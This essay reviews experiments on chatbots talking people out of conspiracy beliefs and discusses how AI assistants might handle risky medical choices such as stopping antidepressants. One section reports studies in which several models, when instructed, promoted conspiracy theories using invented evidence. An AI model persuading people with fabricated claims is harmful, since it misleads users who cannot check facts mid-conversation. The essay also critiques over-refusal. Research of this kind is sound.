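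The study's American participants described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Most then had a three-round conversation with the model, lasting about eight minutes, in which it tried to talk them out of the theory. The others talked with it about something unrelated, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

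In the first experiment, the conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated chat. Belief fell by 21% among those who discussed their theory and by 1% among the rest. About 27% of the first group ended below the midpoint of the scale, meaning they now thought the theory more likely false than true. In a second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. The effect in the first experiment had not measurably faded when the researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months.

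Several findings suggest the result was not just politeness towards a persistent chatbot. One is the two-month follow-up. Another is that belief in conspiracy theories the conversation never touched also fell, by about 3 points. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the model as true and one as misleading. The model did not significantly lower belief among the few participants who had named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra drug experiments on unwitting people.

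*Science*, which published the paper, has since attached an expression of concern to it, after the researchers reported errors in their public data. They had inconsistently applied their rules for excluding participants, and a mistake in merging code had added stray rows, according to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers updated the archive, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in September 2026, and its main analyses now include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190. They still show a drop of about 20% that lasts two months, though the detailed figures above come from the original analysis and may shift a little. Nyhan says he and his students have reproduced the result in two experiments of their own, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Those experiments are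 more reassuring than the reanalysis because Nyhan's group collected new data.

Variants of the method have worked on newer and more political beliefs. Costello and colleagues ran one in the days after the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump, while conspiracy theories about it were still forming. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed fraud had affected the 2020 election. Conversations that addressed each person's own claims lowered their confidence in those claims, compared with either an unrelated chat or a plain statement that the claim was incorrect. Appealing to participants' values as well made no significant difference.

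### Removing one feature at a time

Something other than the evidence might explain these results. People may defer to an AI because it seems neutral, enjoy having a patient listener, or give in to the amount of text. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested such explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Their first study used GPT-4 and 1,290 people who believed a conspiracy theory, and whose confidence in it averaged about 82 at the start.

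| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| Warned people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |
| Told the AI to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| Told the AI to be as brief as it could | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
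| Left people's own evidence out of the statement they rated | 13.3 | 9.7 to 16.9 |
| Had people rate their belief before setting out their evidence | 10.3 | 6.8 to 13.8 |
| Told the AI to use no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |

Only the last change, removing evidence, clearly weakened the effect. The model still said that the theory was false, but it used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling instead. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked the person to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other conditions.

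The other rows are less conclusive than they look, because each of those groups had fewer than 170 people. The comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the full effect. Warning people about the AI's aim might therefore not reduce the effect at all, or might reduce it by several points. However, the data make it very unlikely that any change except removing the evidence cut the effect by more than half.

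The second study used GPT-5.2 and had 903 participants. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, by 11.8 after a single message tailored to the person's theory, and by 1.4 after a chat about something else. The researchers estimate that the single message had 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 100%. One good answer seems to produce most of the effect, though the back-and-forth may add something.

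Warmth made little visible difference. When the researchers told the model to inform rather than persuade, it did much less to build rapport, but belief fell just as far. Belief changed more in conversations where the model rebutted claims with facts and cited credible sources and experts more often, while rapport was unrelated to the size of the change. These differences between conversations are only correlations, because the researchers didn't vary rapport by itself.

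These results count against a strong version of Kahan's theory. If believers were mainly protecting their place in a group, people whose friends and relatives shared their belief should have barely changed their minds. In the second study, the quarter of participants whose belief had the most support among people close to them still lowered it by about 7 points more than similar people in the unrelated chat. There may be a weaker social effect that the study was too small to detect.

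These people became less sure of the theory, but most still thought it more likely true than not. In the first study, belief after the standard conversation averaged about 70, and five in six of those who started above the midpoint stayed at or above it. A parent who goes from 80% to 70% sure that vaccines cause autism will probably still refuse them.

Believers also became less convinced of their theory after talking to a different kind of chatbot, one that asked them to reflect on the theory's uncertainties, according to *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks to diminish conspiracy*. Supplying facts may therefore not be the only approach that works, even if it is the best tested.

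### Distrusting the chatbot as well

Someone who thinks official bodies lie may think the same of the technology company behind an AI assistant. Costello and colleagues pooled three of their experiments, with 2,594 people, and found that people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, by about 2 points for each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale. Even people well below average in trust lowered their belief by 10.7 points relative to those who had an unrelated chat.

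In the 2024 experiments, Costello and colleagues also found that the conversations reduced belief less among people with less trust in institutions, which is the finding closest to the parent's case. In the one experiment that measured this trust, no other characteristic better predicted how much a person's belief would change. Belief still fell in every subgroup they examined, by an estimated 7 to 21 points, approximately.

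Surveys of trust can't show that distrust makes people resist evidence, because distrustful people also differ from others in other ways. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) instead created distrust in an experiment, reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Their 2,144 American participants each held an economic belief that most economists reject, for example that rent control helps renters overall or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before talking to ChatGPT, some participants read that its training data favoured the other party's sources. The strongest version of this message added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

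People who saw no warning moved 1.20 points towards the economists' view on a scale from 0 to 4. Those who saw the strongest warning moved 0.86 points, or 28% less. Among people who had held their belief firmly, 34% reversed it completely without a warning and 22% did so with one. In the transcripts, warned participants wrote more and argued back harder.

DiGiuseppe and Robison take the extra arguing as a sign of partisan motivated reasoning. Druckman and McGrath's objection applies here too, because a person who has just learned that an adviser may be biased has good reason to test that adviser's arguments. Either way, the arguments kept most of their persuasive effect, and people who distrusted the speaker could still recognise a good one.

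Experiments that change only the chatbot's label have produced conflicting results. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. The label made no significant difference to how much the conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs, although a fifth of the "expert" group suspected an AI.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test using only conspiracy theories about Covid-19. Compared with an unrelated chat, belief fell by 13.8 points more when people thought they were talking to a human and 7.9 points more when they knew it was an AI, although the researchers had expected the AI label to help. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral, which seemed to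 account for much of the gap. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, but those people resembled the rest in age, education and starting belief.

Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI when their health is at stake, and that they have become generally warier of it. Both claims are plausible, but neither has much direct evidence yet. An assistant can't honestly pass itself off as human, so the smaller figure is more realistic for the parent. The result also somewhat supports sending the parent to a doctor they trust, who could make the same argument more effectively.

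### Paid volunteers and stated beliefs

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were online workers paid to finish the conversation. They signed up without knowing it would be about a conspiracy theory, so the sample isn't limited to people who enjoy having their views challenged. But someone who isn't being paid can close the window at the first unwelcome sentence, and the most committed believers may never ask a chatbot at all.

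The main outcome was a rating on a scale, and the researchers know little about what participants did afterwards. In 2024, people who had talked about their theory said they were more willing to unfollow accounts that promote it and to argue with others who believe it. Their interest in joining a protest was low from the start and didn't change significantly. No experiment in this series tracked whether parents later had a child vaccinated.

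There is also little sign that people came to trust the institution. Hopkins and colleagues report a fall in belief in election fraud, but that isn't the same as confidence in the officials who will run the next election. The Auricle trial in Hong Kong found a short-term gain in trust in government vaccine information, but no significant lasting gain. A person can accept that an agency was right about one thing and still think it lies about other things.

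If evidence changes someone's belief but not their distrust of an institution, whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the institution deserves trust. A parent who accepts that vaccines don't cause autism and still distrusts the CDC's current website is right about both. An assistant that aimed to restore trust in the agency would have to talk this parent out of a sound judgement. Continued distrust matters more when it is unwarranted, because the parent will be just as suspicious of the next vaccine and need the same long conversation again.

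### When the model argues for the conspiracy

A chatbot that can use facts to talk people out of false beliefs might also use claims that look like facts to talk them into false beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each person chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and fact-checking classed about nine in ten of these theories as false. The researchers then told a model to argue either for or against the theory, and afterwards corrected any false claims it made.

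| Model and instructions | Belief after it argued for the theory | Belief after it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | up 13.6 | down 12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | up 11.9 | down 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | up 4.6 | down 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | up 23.2 | down 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | up 16.1 | down 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | up 20.9 | down 18.5 |

When the model was free to lie, arguing for the truth was not consistently more persuasive on average than arguing against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as readily as the version without safeguards. In the last study, which explicitly allowed models to invent evidence, about 41% of the checked claims Claude made for the theories were false, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. Participants could not practically check a dozen factual claims during a conversation.

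Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 ignored the instruction in most conversations and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points when it was supposed to rise. Developers can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, though three of the four companies hadn't done so with the models in this study. All four have since released newer models.

When GPT-4o was told to use only accurate claims, it became about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but remained almost as effective at refuting them. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model began assembling true facts and ended up arguing against the theory. This is the best evidence in the study that truth helps a speaker persuade, though that advantage depends on the speaker sticking to the truth.

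Even then, belief in the theories rose slightly, because a speaker can mislead with true statements. An AI assistant could correctly tell the parent that autism diagnoses have risen over the same decades in which children began receiving more vaccines. If it left out that doctors had widened the definition of autism in those years, the parent would be misled even though every sentence was true. Rules against selective emphasis, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both written, therefore matter as much as rules against false claims.

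A few results do suggest that the truth has an advantage. In the first study, belief shifted by 40 points or more in 16% of people when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Correcting the model's false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. People were also much more willing to write a post against a theory after hearing it refuted than to write one in its favour after hearing it promoted, possibly because they care more about accuracy when their name is attached.

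People's opinions of the chatbot were a poor guide to its honesty. In the first two studies, they rated the model that argued for the conspiracy theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it. But across all four studies, the ratings favoured the model that argued against the theory, so people did not generally prefer to be misled.

### Which position the results support

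These experiments support independent judgement most. A model that examined a person's reasons and answered them with evidence changed beliefs that many psychologists had thought almost impossible to change. It did so after announcing its aim, and it also persuaded people who distrusted institutions or AI, though to a lesser degree. The support for independent judgement is conditional, because a model with the wrong conclusion could probably have been about as persuasive. Persuasion by an assistant is acceptable when the assistant's conclusion is sound and it presents the evidence fairly, and the size of the effect can't establish either.

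Deference works poorly if the assistant only tells the parent what the institution says. In the election experiments, simply stating that a claim was incorrect changed beliefs less than answering it. But citing experts was associated with larger changes in belief, so an assistant has no reason to hide that pediatricians agree. It should also give their reasons, which a parent can weigh without trusting the pediatricians.

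The results support one part of the case for neutrality. A model used to inform people changed their beliefs about as much as one used to persuade them, though the study was fairly small. OpenAI's rule against trying to persuade users may therefore weaken a model's effect on their beliefs less than critics fear. But the informing model still rebutted the theory, so these experiments don't support only presenting both sides.

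Mediation is harder to judge from this evidence. Rapport had no visible effect on belief, which fits the disappointing trials of sympathetic interviewing, but participants had come to discuss a theory, not how a nurse had treated them. A parent whom a nurse laughed at can't learn from a list of studies whether the clinic will treat them better next time. The experiments suggest spending less of the conversation on general warmth and more on finding out exactly what convinced the parent. If the reason was that a cousin's child stopped talking a week after a vaccination, the assistant should explain that the first signs of autism often become noticeable at about the age when children get that vaccine. It should also explain how researchers have compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children to see whether the timing is a coincidence.

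## How far to respect a dangerous choice

A patient can accept every finding an assistant cites and still decide to stop taking an antidepressant tonight. The patient is then choosing which risks to take, so citing another study may not change the decision. Doctors faced this problem long before AI developers did, and courts have settled much of it for them.

### The right to refuse treatment

An adult who is able to decide may refuse medical treatment, even if the refusal may be fatal and doctors think the reasons are bad. In *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914), Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every adult of sound mind has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body". Lord Donaldson, an English judge, held in *Re T* (1992) that the right doesn't depend on having rational reasons, or any reasons.

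Doctors must also make sure the patient knows the risks of refusing. Rena Truman repeatedly turned down a smear test and died of cervical cancer at 30. Her doctor had recommended the test but never explained the risk of going without it. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), the California Supreme Court held that doctors have a duty to explain that risk. Lawyers call a refusal made with that knowledge informed refusal.

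An assistant can't force treatment on anyone, but it controls what it tells people. It can fail to respect a patient's choice by withholding facts the patient needs, or by repeating a recommendation without giving reasons, as Truman's doctor did.

### Judging whether someone can decide

Doctors use the word capacity for the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso described four abilities that make it up in *Assessing Patients' Capacities to Consent to Treatment* (1988). For the patient who wants to stop an antidepressant, they would look like this:

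- Understanding: the patient can explain that stopping suddenly may cause withdrawal symptoms and that the depression may return.
- Appreciation: the patient recognises that this could happen to them, and not just to other people.
- Reasoning: the patient can compare the options by what matters to them, such as dulled emotions against the risk of a relapse.
- Expressing a choice: the patient can state a decision and keep to it for long enough to act on it.

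The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, requires doctors to assume that an adult has capacity unless they have evidence otherwise, and an unwise decision alone isn't enough evidence.

Distrust mainly raises doubts about appreciation, because a patient who thinks psychiatrists exaggerate may deny that a warning applies to them. Grisso and Appelbaum wrote that disbelief shows a lack of appreciation only if it is substantially irrational, comes from impaired thinking or emotion, and bears on the decision. A patient who distrusts psychiatrists because they long played down withdrawal doesn't fit that description, since the complaint is partly true. Someone who picked up a false accusation from a friend doesn't fit it either, since many people whose capacity nobody questions also hold mistaken beliefs.

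A serious mental illness doesn't by itself justify overriding a person's choice. In *Re C* (1994), a man with paranoid schizophrenia refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous leg, although the surgeon gave him about a 15% chance of surviving without the operation. He also falsely believed that he had had a great career in medicine. An English judge found that he understood and believed what the surgeon had told him about his leg and upheld his refusal, and the man survived.

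Scott Starson, a Canadian with bipolar disorder, refused medication because it slowed his thinking and would end his work in physics. In *Starson v. Swayze* (2003), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld his right to refuse. It held that a patient doesn't have to call his condition an illness, as long as he can recognise that it may affect him. Starson's health later worsened until a review board found him incapable and doctors treated him. Respecting refusals does real harm in some cases, even though others end well.

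An assistant can't tell from a few typed messages whether a patient has the capacity to make a decision. It can presume that an adult does, ask the patient to explain the risks in their own words, and look for signs that something has changed, such as several nights without sleep.

### Withholding information for someone's own good

Epistemic paternalism means controlling what information someone gets, or how they get it, to improve their beliefs without their consent. Goldman, who devised the tests for choosing between experts, defended some forms of it in *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991). His main example is a judge who keeps evidence of a defendant's earlier crimes from the jury. Jurors tend to give such evidence too much weight, so they may reach more accurate verdicts without it.

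The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij went further in *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013). He argues that people are too confident in their own judgement to correct their biases voluntarily, so others may sometimes have to interfere without asking. He would allow this only when the evidence makes it highly likely that everyone affected will end up better informed or with more accurate beliefs, and when the interference does not conflict with moral or other reasons.

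On this view, an assistant might avoid mentioning that many people come off antidepressants without much trouble, in case the patient concludes that stopping tonight is safe. But Ahlstrom-Vij's own condition is hard for an assistant to meet because it talks to a huge number of people, and an omission that corrects one patient's overconfidence will leave an anxious patient believing that they can never stop.

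Courts also have safeguards that a chatbot lacks. The rules for keeping evidence from a jury are public, lawyers for both sides can argue about them, and an appeal court can review the judge's decision. A patient whose assistant leaves out facts without saying so cannot object. If the patient later finds the missing facts, they will have good reason to distrust the assistant as well as the psychiatrist.

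Another objection is that people have a claim to make up their own minds, even when someone else could improve their beliefs. This objection is especially strong here because the patient has to live with the result. Unlike hiding a fact from a juror, which protects the defendant, hiding one from the patient takes part of the decision away from the person it affects most.

An assistant still has to choose what to say, and it can often do so with the patient's agreement. Askell and colleagues give the example of someone with a difficult diagnosis who may not want to hear the odds that a treatment will work. Claude can gently find out what the person wants to know, rather than deciding for them that the odds would be upsetting.

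### How the developers weigh harm

Anthropic asks Claude to weigh several features of a possible harm rather than apply one rule. The table applies some of these features to the patient and to a parent who refuses antibiotics for a child with bacterial meningitis, an infection around the brain.

| What Claude should weigh | Patient stopping an antidepressant | Parent refusing antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
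| Probability | Withdrawal symptoms are common, but severe ones are much rarer | Very high |
| Severity and reversibility | Most symptoms pass, but a relapse can end in suicide | Death or brain damage, sometimes within a day |
| Consent | The patient accepts the risk | The child has not accepted it |
| Vulnerability | Depression may affect the patient's judgement | The child depends on the parent for help |
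| Difference Claude's answer makes | Small if it repeats public leaflets | Possibly large if a clear warning gets the child to hospital |

Askell and colleagues say that Claude may express concern about a legal but very dangerous activity but should respect that the decision belongs to the person. They also treat harm that Claude causes on its own initiative as worse than harm that follows from a request. An assistant that suggested unprompted that a patient give up the drug would therefore deserve more blame than one that explained how to come off it when a patient asked.

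Askell and colleagues don't regard an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. They worry that training Claude always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might teach it to see itself as caring more about "covering myself" than about the person's needs. Users who only want to vent can ask Claude to stop suggesting therapy if nothing indicates that they are at risk.

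OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec relies more on specific rules. On medical questions, it keeps the 2024 rule that the model should inform users without giving advice that belongs to a licensed professional. If a user feels dizzy on standing up, the model should explain that a drop in blood pressure is a typical cause, without diagnosing the user.

Under OpenAI's rules for conversations about mental health, the model should acknowledge the user's feelings and should not diagnose, recommend "specific treatments or medication", or quit the conversation. Under separate rules, it must not encourage self-harm, delusions or mania, and neither users nor developers can switch those rules off. OpenAI listed no change to any of these rules in its August 2026 update. It reorganised the document that October, but Mowshowitz thought the substance changed little.

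The October 2025 ban on recommending medication is a poor reason for a cautious model to withhold useful information about stopping it. The same document promises ChatGPT's users easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information", which surely includes how withdrawal works and when it becomes dangerous. Both companies' rules allow a general explanation of tapering, which means lowering the dose in steps.

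### What happens when people stop suddenly

The clearest evidence on stopping antidepressants suddenly comes from an experiment by Jerrold Rosenbaum, Maurizio Fava and colleagues (1998), *Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitor Discontinuation Syndrome*. They took 242 patients who were well on one of three common drugs and replaced the drug with a placebo for five to eight days, without telling them which days. About 66% of those on paroxetine and 60% of those on sertraline developed a set of withdrawal symptoms, compared with 14% on fluoxetine, which takes weeks to leave the body. An assistant therefore needs to know which drug the patient takes before it says much about the risk.

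Typical symptoms include dizziness, nausea, poor sleep, irritability and sensations like small electric shocks. They usually start within days and fade within weeks, but some people have them for months.

Larger reviews give lower figures. Jonathan Henssler and colleagues (2024) pooled 79 studies with 21,002 patients in *Incidence of Antidepressant Discontinuation Symptoms*. About 31% of people who stopped an antidepressant had at least one symptom, compared with 17% of people who stopped a placebo, so stopping the drug probably causes symptoms in about one person in seven. Roughly one in 35 had severe symptoms.

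Michail Kalfas and colleagues (2025) found that people who had stopped an antidepressant had, a week later, on average only one more symptom than those who hadn't stopped. Critics replied, fairly, that most of the trials lasted a few months at most, while many patients take these drugs for years. Surveys of long-term users report much more trouble, but people who had a bad time are more likely to answer such surveys. Nobody has a reliable figure for someone who stops abruptly after ten years.

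Relapse is a separate risk. In *Maintenance or Discontinuation of Antidepressants in Primary Care* (2021), Gemma Lewis, Louise Marston and colleagues followed 478 British patients who had taken antidepressants for a long time and felt well enough to think about stopping. Half came off them over a period of up to two months. Within a year, 56% of that group had relapsed, compared with 39% of those who continued. The patient can reasonably conclude that stopping makes a relapse more likely, but that many people who stop don't have one within the year.

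How people stop seems to matter too. Debora Zaccoletti and colleagues (2025) compared ways of stopping across 76 randomised trials with over 17,000 people. Tapering over more than four weeks with psychological support prevented relapse about as well as staying on the drug, and better than stopping abruptly. Fewer trials tested that combination than tested stopping or continuing, so the result is less certain than the total number of trials suggests.

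Mark Horowitz and David Taylor explained in *Tapering of SSRI Treatment to Mitigate Withdrawal Symptoms* (2019) why the last few milligrams of an antidepressant can be the hardest to come off. A daily dose of 20 mg of citalopram blocks about 80% of the brain's serotonin transporters, the proteins the drug acts on. A dose of 10 mg still blocks about 70%, and 5 mg blocks nearly 60%. Stopping from 5 mg therefore removes much more of the drug's effect at once than cutting from 20 mg to 10 mg. They recommend making the reductions smaller as the dose falls. The pharmacology is sound, but researchers have done few randomised trials of very slow tapers, so the best speed is still uncertain.

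### Three ways to answer the patient

Suppose the patient writes, "Psychiatrists are drug pushers and I'm throwing these pills away tonight."

An assistant doesn't protect the patient by refusing to discuss the subject. The patient can stop without its help, and may next ask a forum where strangers recommend quitting all at once.

Repeating "see your doctor" is better, because a prescriber can make stopping the medication safer. But the patient has just explained why they don't want to see one. If the assistant says nothing else, the patient may stop tonight without knowing that they could taper off instead or which symptoms need urgent help.

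In the best reply, the assistant first says plainly that stopping tonight is a bad idea, and that this doesn't mean staying on the drug for ever. It explains withdrawal and relapse, acknowledges that psychiatrists underestimated withdrawal, and describes how a taper works. It then asks which drug the patient takes, at what dose and for how long, and why they want to stop tonight. The assistant should also ask directly about thoughts of suicide. Research has found no sign that asking puts the idea into people's heads.

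A patient who objects to psychiatrists may still accept a family doctor, a prescribing nurse, a pharmacist or a different psychiatrist. The assistant can draft a request that doesn't require the patient to agree with psychiatry about anything else: "I have decided to come off sertraline and would like help doing it gradually."

The main argument against explaining tapering is that it may encourage some people to stop a drug they would otherwise have kept taking. Askell and colleagues recommend imagining 1,000 people sending the same message and choosing the best reply for the whole group. Suppose that if the assistant refuses to discuss tapering, 600 will stop tonight and 400 will keep taking the drug. If it explains tapering, 200 of the 600 will taper instead, but 50 of the 400 will also taper.

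The number of people who give up the drug has risen from 600 to 650, and the number who stop suddenly has fallen from 600 to 400. If the extra 50 face the added relapse risk that Lewis and colleagues found, 17 percentage points, about eight or nine more of them will relapse within a year. Against that, 200 people avoid a sudden stop, and some of the 50 may have had good reasons to come off the drug. The explanation looks worthwhile on these numbers, but it wouldn't be if it led several hundred people to give up a drug they needed. An assistant can reduce that danger by describing the benefits of continuing as clearly as it describes how to stop.

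An assistant can give this information without endorsing the choice, just as a pharmacist can hand out clean needles without recommending heroin. Reviews of needle exchanges have found a drop in risky injecting and no increase in drug use. The assistant can say that it advises against stopping tonight, then explain how to lower the risk if the patient is going to stop anyway.

### What the assistant can't safely supply

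Explaining how tapering generally works is different from giving a patient a personal schedule. An assistant that tells a patient to take 10 mg for two weeks and then 5 mg may not know that the patient also takes another drug, is pregnant or has had a manic episode. It can't prescribe the liquid or small tablets that a slow taper often needs. Crushing a slow-release capsule can deliver the whole dose at once. The assistant can help the patient draft a schedule, but a prescriber or pharmacist should check it.

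The assistant also cannot reliably tell withdrawal from a relapse. Dizziness and electric-shock sensations within a few days point to withdrawal, while low mood that builds over weeks or months points to relapse, but the two overlap. Someone who knows the patient can help by noticing changes the patient misses.

If a patient decides to stop taking an antidepressant, the assistant should warn them to get urgent help for suicidal thoughts, a seizure, severe confusion, or days of high energy with almost no sleep. It should also ask what they plan to take instead. People who distrust drug companies sometimes turn to St John's wort, a herbal remedy that can cause a dangerous reaction if they take it while the antidepressant is still in their body.

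The right advice can also change completely depending on the drug. Suddenly stopping a tranquilliser such as diazepam after long use can cause fatal seizures, and many people take one alongside an antidepressant. However, a few serious drug reactions are reasons to stop at once under medical care, so "never stop suddenly" is good general advice that isn't safe for every patient.

### Replacing cancer treatment with alternative medicine

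Some choices allow much less time to reconsider. In *Use of Alternative Medicine for Cancer and Its Impact on Survival*, Skyler Johnson and colleagues (2018) studied patients whose cancer had not spread to distant parts of the body. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Forgoing Conventional Cancer Treatments for Alternative Medicine Increases Risk of Death*, 281 of the 1.68 million patients in a US registry had refused conventional treatment and used an unproven therapy from someone without medical training. The researchers compared almost all of these 281 patients with 560 similar patients who had conventional treatment.

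The hazard ratio was 2.50 (95% confidence interval 1.88 to 3.27), according to the study's abstract on theMednet, a site where doctors exchange advice. This means that at any given time, patients who had chosen alternative medicine were dying at about two and a half times the rate of conventionally treated patients. The share of patients who die over several years differs by a smaller factor. If 20% of conventionally treated patients died within five years, a constant hazard ratio of 2.5 would imply that about 43% of the other group did.

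The ratio was 5.68 for breast cancer, 4.57 for colorectal cancer and 2.17 for lung cancer. Men with prostate cancer did about equally well with either choice during the study, probably because early prostate cancer often grows slowly. An assistant that quoted 2.5 to every cancer patient would frighten some needlessly and reassure others far too much.

The study can't prove the choice caused all of the difference, because patients chose their own treatment. Those who chose alternative medicine were younger and healthier on average, which should have helped them. The registry recorded only initial treatment, so some may have had surgery or chemotherapy later. If so, the study probably understates the danger of never having either. The alternative medicine group included only people who had refused conventional treatment, so the study provides no evidence against using acupuncture for nausea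 during chemotherapy.

Ayoade, Caturegli and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Complementary and Alternative Medicine in the Management of Breast Cancer*, examined later records from the same registry. Five-year survival was 85.4% among women who had only conventional treatment and 60.1% among the 273 who had only alternative medicine. After adjustment for age, stage and other differences, the hazard ratio was 3.67, close to the 3.53 for women who had no treatment.

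Women who combined the two had a ratio of 1.45, but many had skipped part of their conventional treatment. Among those with the earliest-stage cancer, 35% had radiotherapy, compared with 62% of women who had only conventional treatment.

Jeitler and Cramer (2026), in *When “CAM” is not CAM*, object that the registry covers only a tiny group of people who use alternative therapies. They cite a survey in which 43.6% of adults with a recent breast cancer diagnosis used some complementary approach, usually alongside their treatment. They add that the registry lacked the cancer's stage for over a third of the women and that the analysis left out important features of the tumours. Their criticism weakens any claim about yoga or massage and makes the exact ratios less certain. They still agree that replacing standard treatment is a legitimate worry.

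Suppose a woman with early breast cancer tells an assistant that oncologists are in it for the money and that she will treat herself with a diet. The assistant should tell her that this choice could kill her, and that the cancer may become incurable while she waits. She still has the right to refuse. The assistant can ask whether she objects to all treatment or mainly to chemotherapy, because a woman who fears chemotherapy may accept surgery. It can also suggest a second opinion at a hospital that won't earn anything from treating her.

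Jeffrey White, who directed the National Cancer Institute's office for alternative medicine, said that many patients hide their use of alternative therapies because doctors have dismissed them. The assistant should encourage a user with cancer to tell whoever treats her about any such therapies she uses, since some supplements interfere with cancer drugs.

### When someone else bears the risk

People can accept risks only for themselves. A patient with epilepsy who stops taking medication can accept the risk of a seizure at home, but can't accept the risk of a crash on behalf of other people on the road. An assistant can respect the decision to stop the medication and still say firmly that the patient mustn't drive.

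Courts give parents less freedom over their children's treatment than over their own. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), a case about child labour, the US Supreme Court wrote that "parents may be free to become martyrs themselves" but may not make martyrs of their children. The pediatrician and ethicist Douglas Diekema argued in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment* (2004) that the state should step in when a refusal puts a child at significant risk of serious harm that treatment would probably prevent, and no milder measure would work.

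Refusing a routine vaccine usually falls short of that threshold, because the risk to one child on one day is small when few people have the disease. Refusal may meet the threshold during a measles outbreak or after a bite from a rabid dog. In ordinary times, an assistant can leave the vaccine decision to the parent while being franker than it would be with an adult deciding for themselves. It should consider the child's interests even if the parent never mentions them.

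Untreated meningitis is far too dangerous for an assistant to defer to a parent who wants to use herbs instead of medical care. *A taxonomy of risk‐associated alternative health practices* mentions an Alberta couple whose son died of it after they treated him with natural remedies. If a parent describes a child with a fever, a stiff neck and unusual drowsiness and asks which herbs to use, the assistant should tell them to call an ambulance now. It should not recommend a herb, even in addition to the call, because preparing one takes time.

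In *Gillick* (1985), Britain's highest court held that a child under 16 who fully understands a treatment may consent to it, though English courts have since overruled teenagers who refused treatment that would save their lives. OpenAI's rules for users aged 13 to 17, added in December 2025, require the model to encourage them to involve trusted adults and to refuse to help conceal harm. If a 15-year-old wants to stop an antidepressant secretly, the assistant should therefore explain why stopping suddenly is risky and help them tell a parent, or another trusted adult if home isn't safe. It shouldn't help them hide the tablets.

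### When there is no time to discuss it

In an emergency, doctors may treat an unconscious adult without consent, because they can assume that most people would want to live. If they know that the patient validly refused the treatment beforehand, they must respect that refusal. An assistant's user is conscious, so in practice an emergency changes the order and tone of the answer. If someone has crushing chest pain and says that hospitals kill people, the assistant should tell them to call an ambulance before it discusses hospitals' safety record.

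OpenAI's October 2025 example for emergencies is too tentative. A user smells a strong gas leak in the kitchen, and in the preferred reply the assistant says they "might consider leaving the area immediately". People should leave at once, avoid touching switches, and call from outside. Soft wording is a sensible way to respect choices about a career or a treatment plan, but during a gas leak it could make a person hesitate.

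If the user still refuses an ambulance, the assistant should keep talking. It can ask whether someone is with them, whether a relative could drive them to a hospital they dislike less, and which symptom would change their mind. If the assistant can't call for help itself, it should say so clearly, since a frightened person may assume it can.

### When distrust is part of a delusion

Someone can check a user's claim that their psychiatrist takes money from drug companies, but a claim that the psychiatrist put a transmitter in their tablets may be a delusion. A delusion is a fixed false belief that doesn't change with evidence and that the person's community usually doesn't share. A belief can be false or unpopular without being a delusion, but a delusion is more likely if the person is severely afraid, isn't sleeping enough, or feels that messages are aimed at them alone.

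Clinicians can mistake a true story for a delusion, an error psychologists call the "Martha Mitchell effect". Mitchell, the wife of President Nixon's former attorney general, said that officials were involved in illegal activity during the Watergate scandal, and people dismissed her as unstable. An assistant can't check what happened, so it should neither diagnose the patient nor declare that the patient's story is true.

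OpenAI wants the model to acknowledge the feeling without affirming the belief. In one example, a user under stress believes that television newscasters can read their thoughts, and asks why they are being targeted. The model should say that it can't give a reason, that stress can bring on experiences like this, and that a clinician or someone the user trusts might help. OpenAI treats a reply listing hidden microphones and satellites as a violation.

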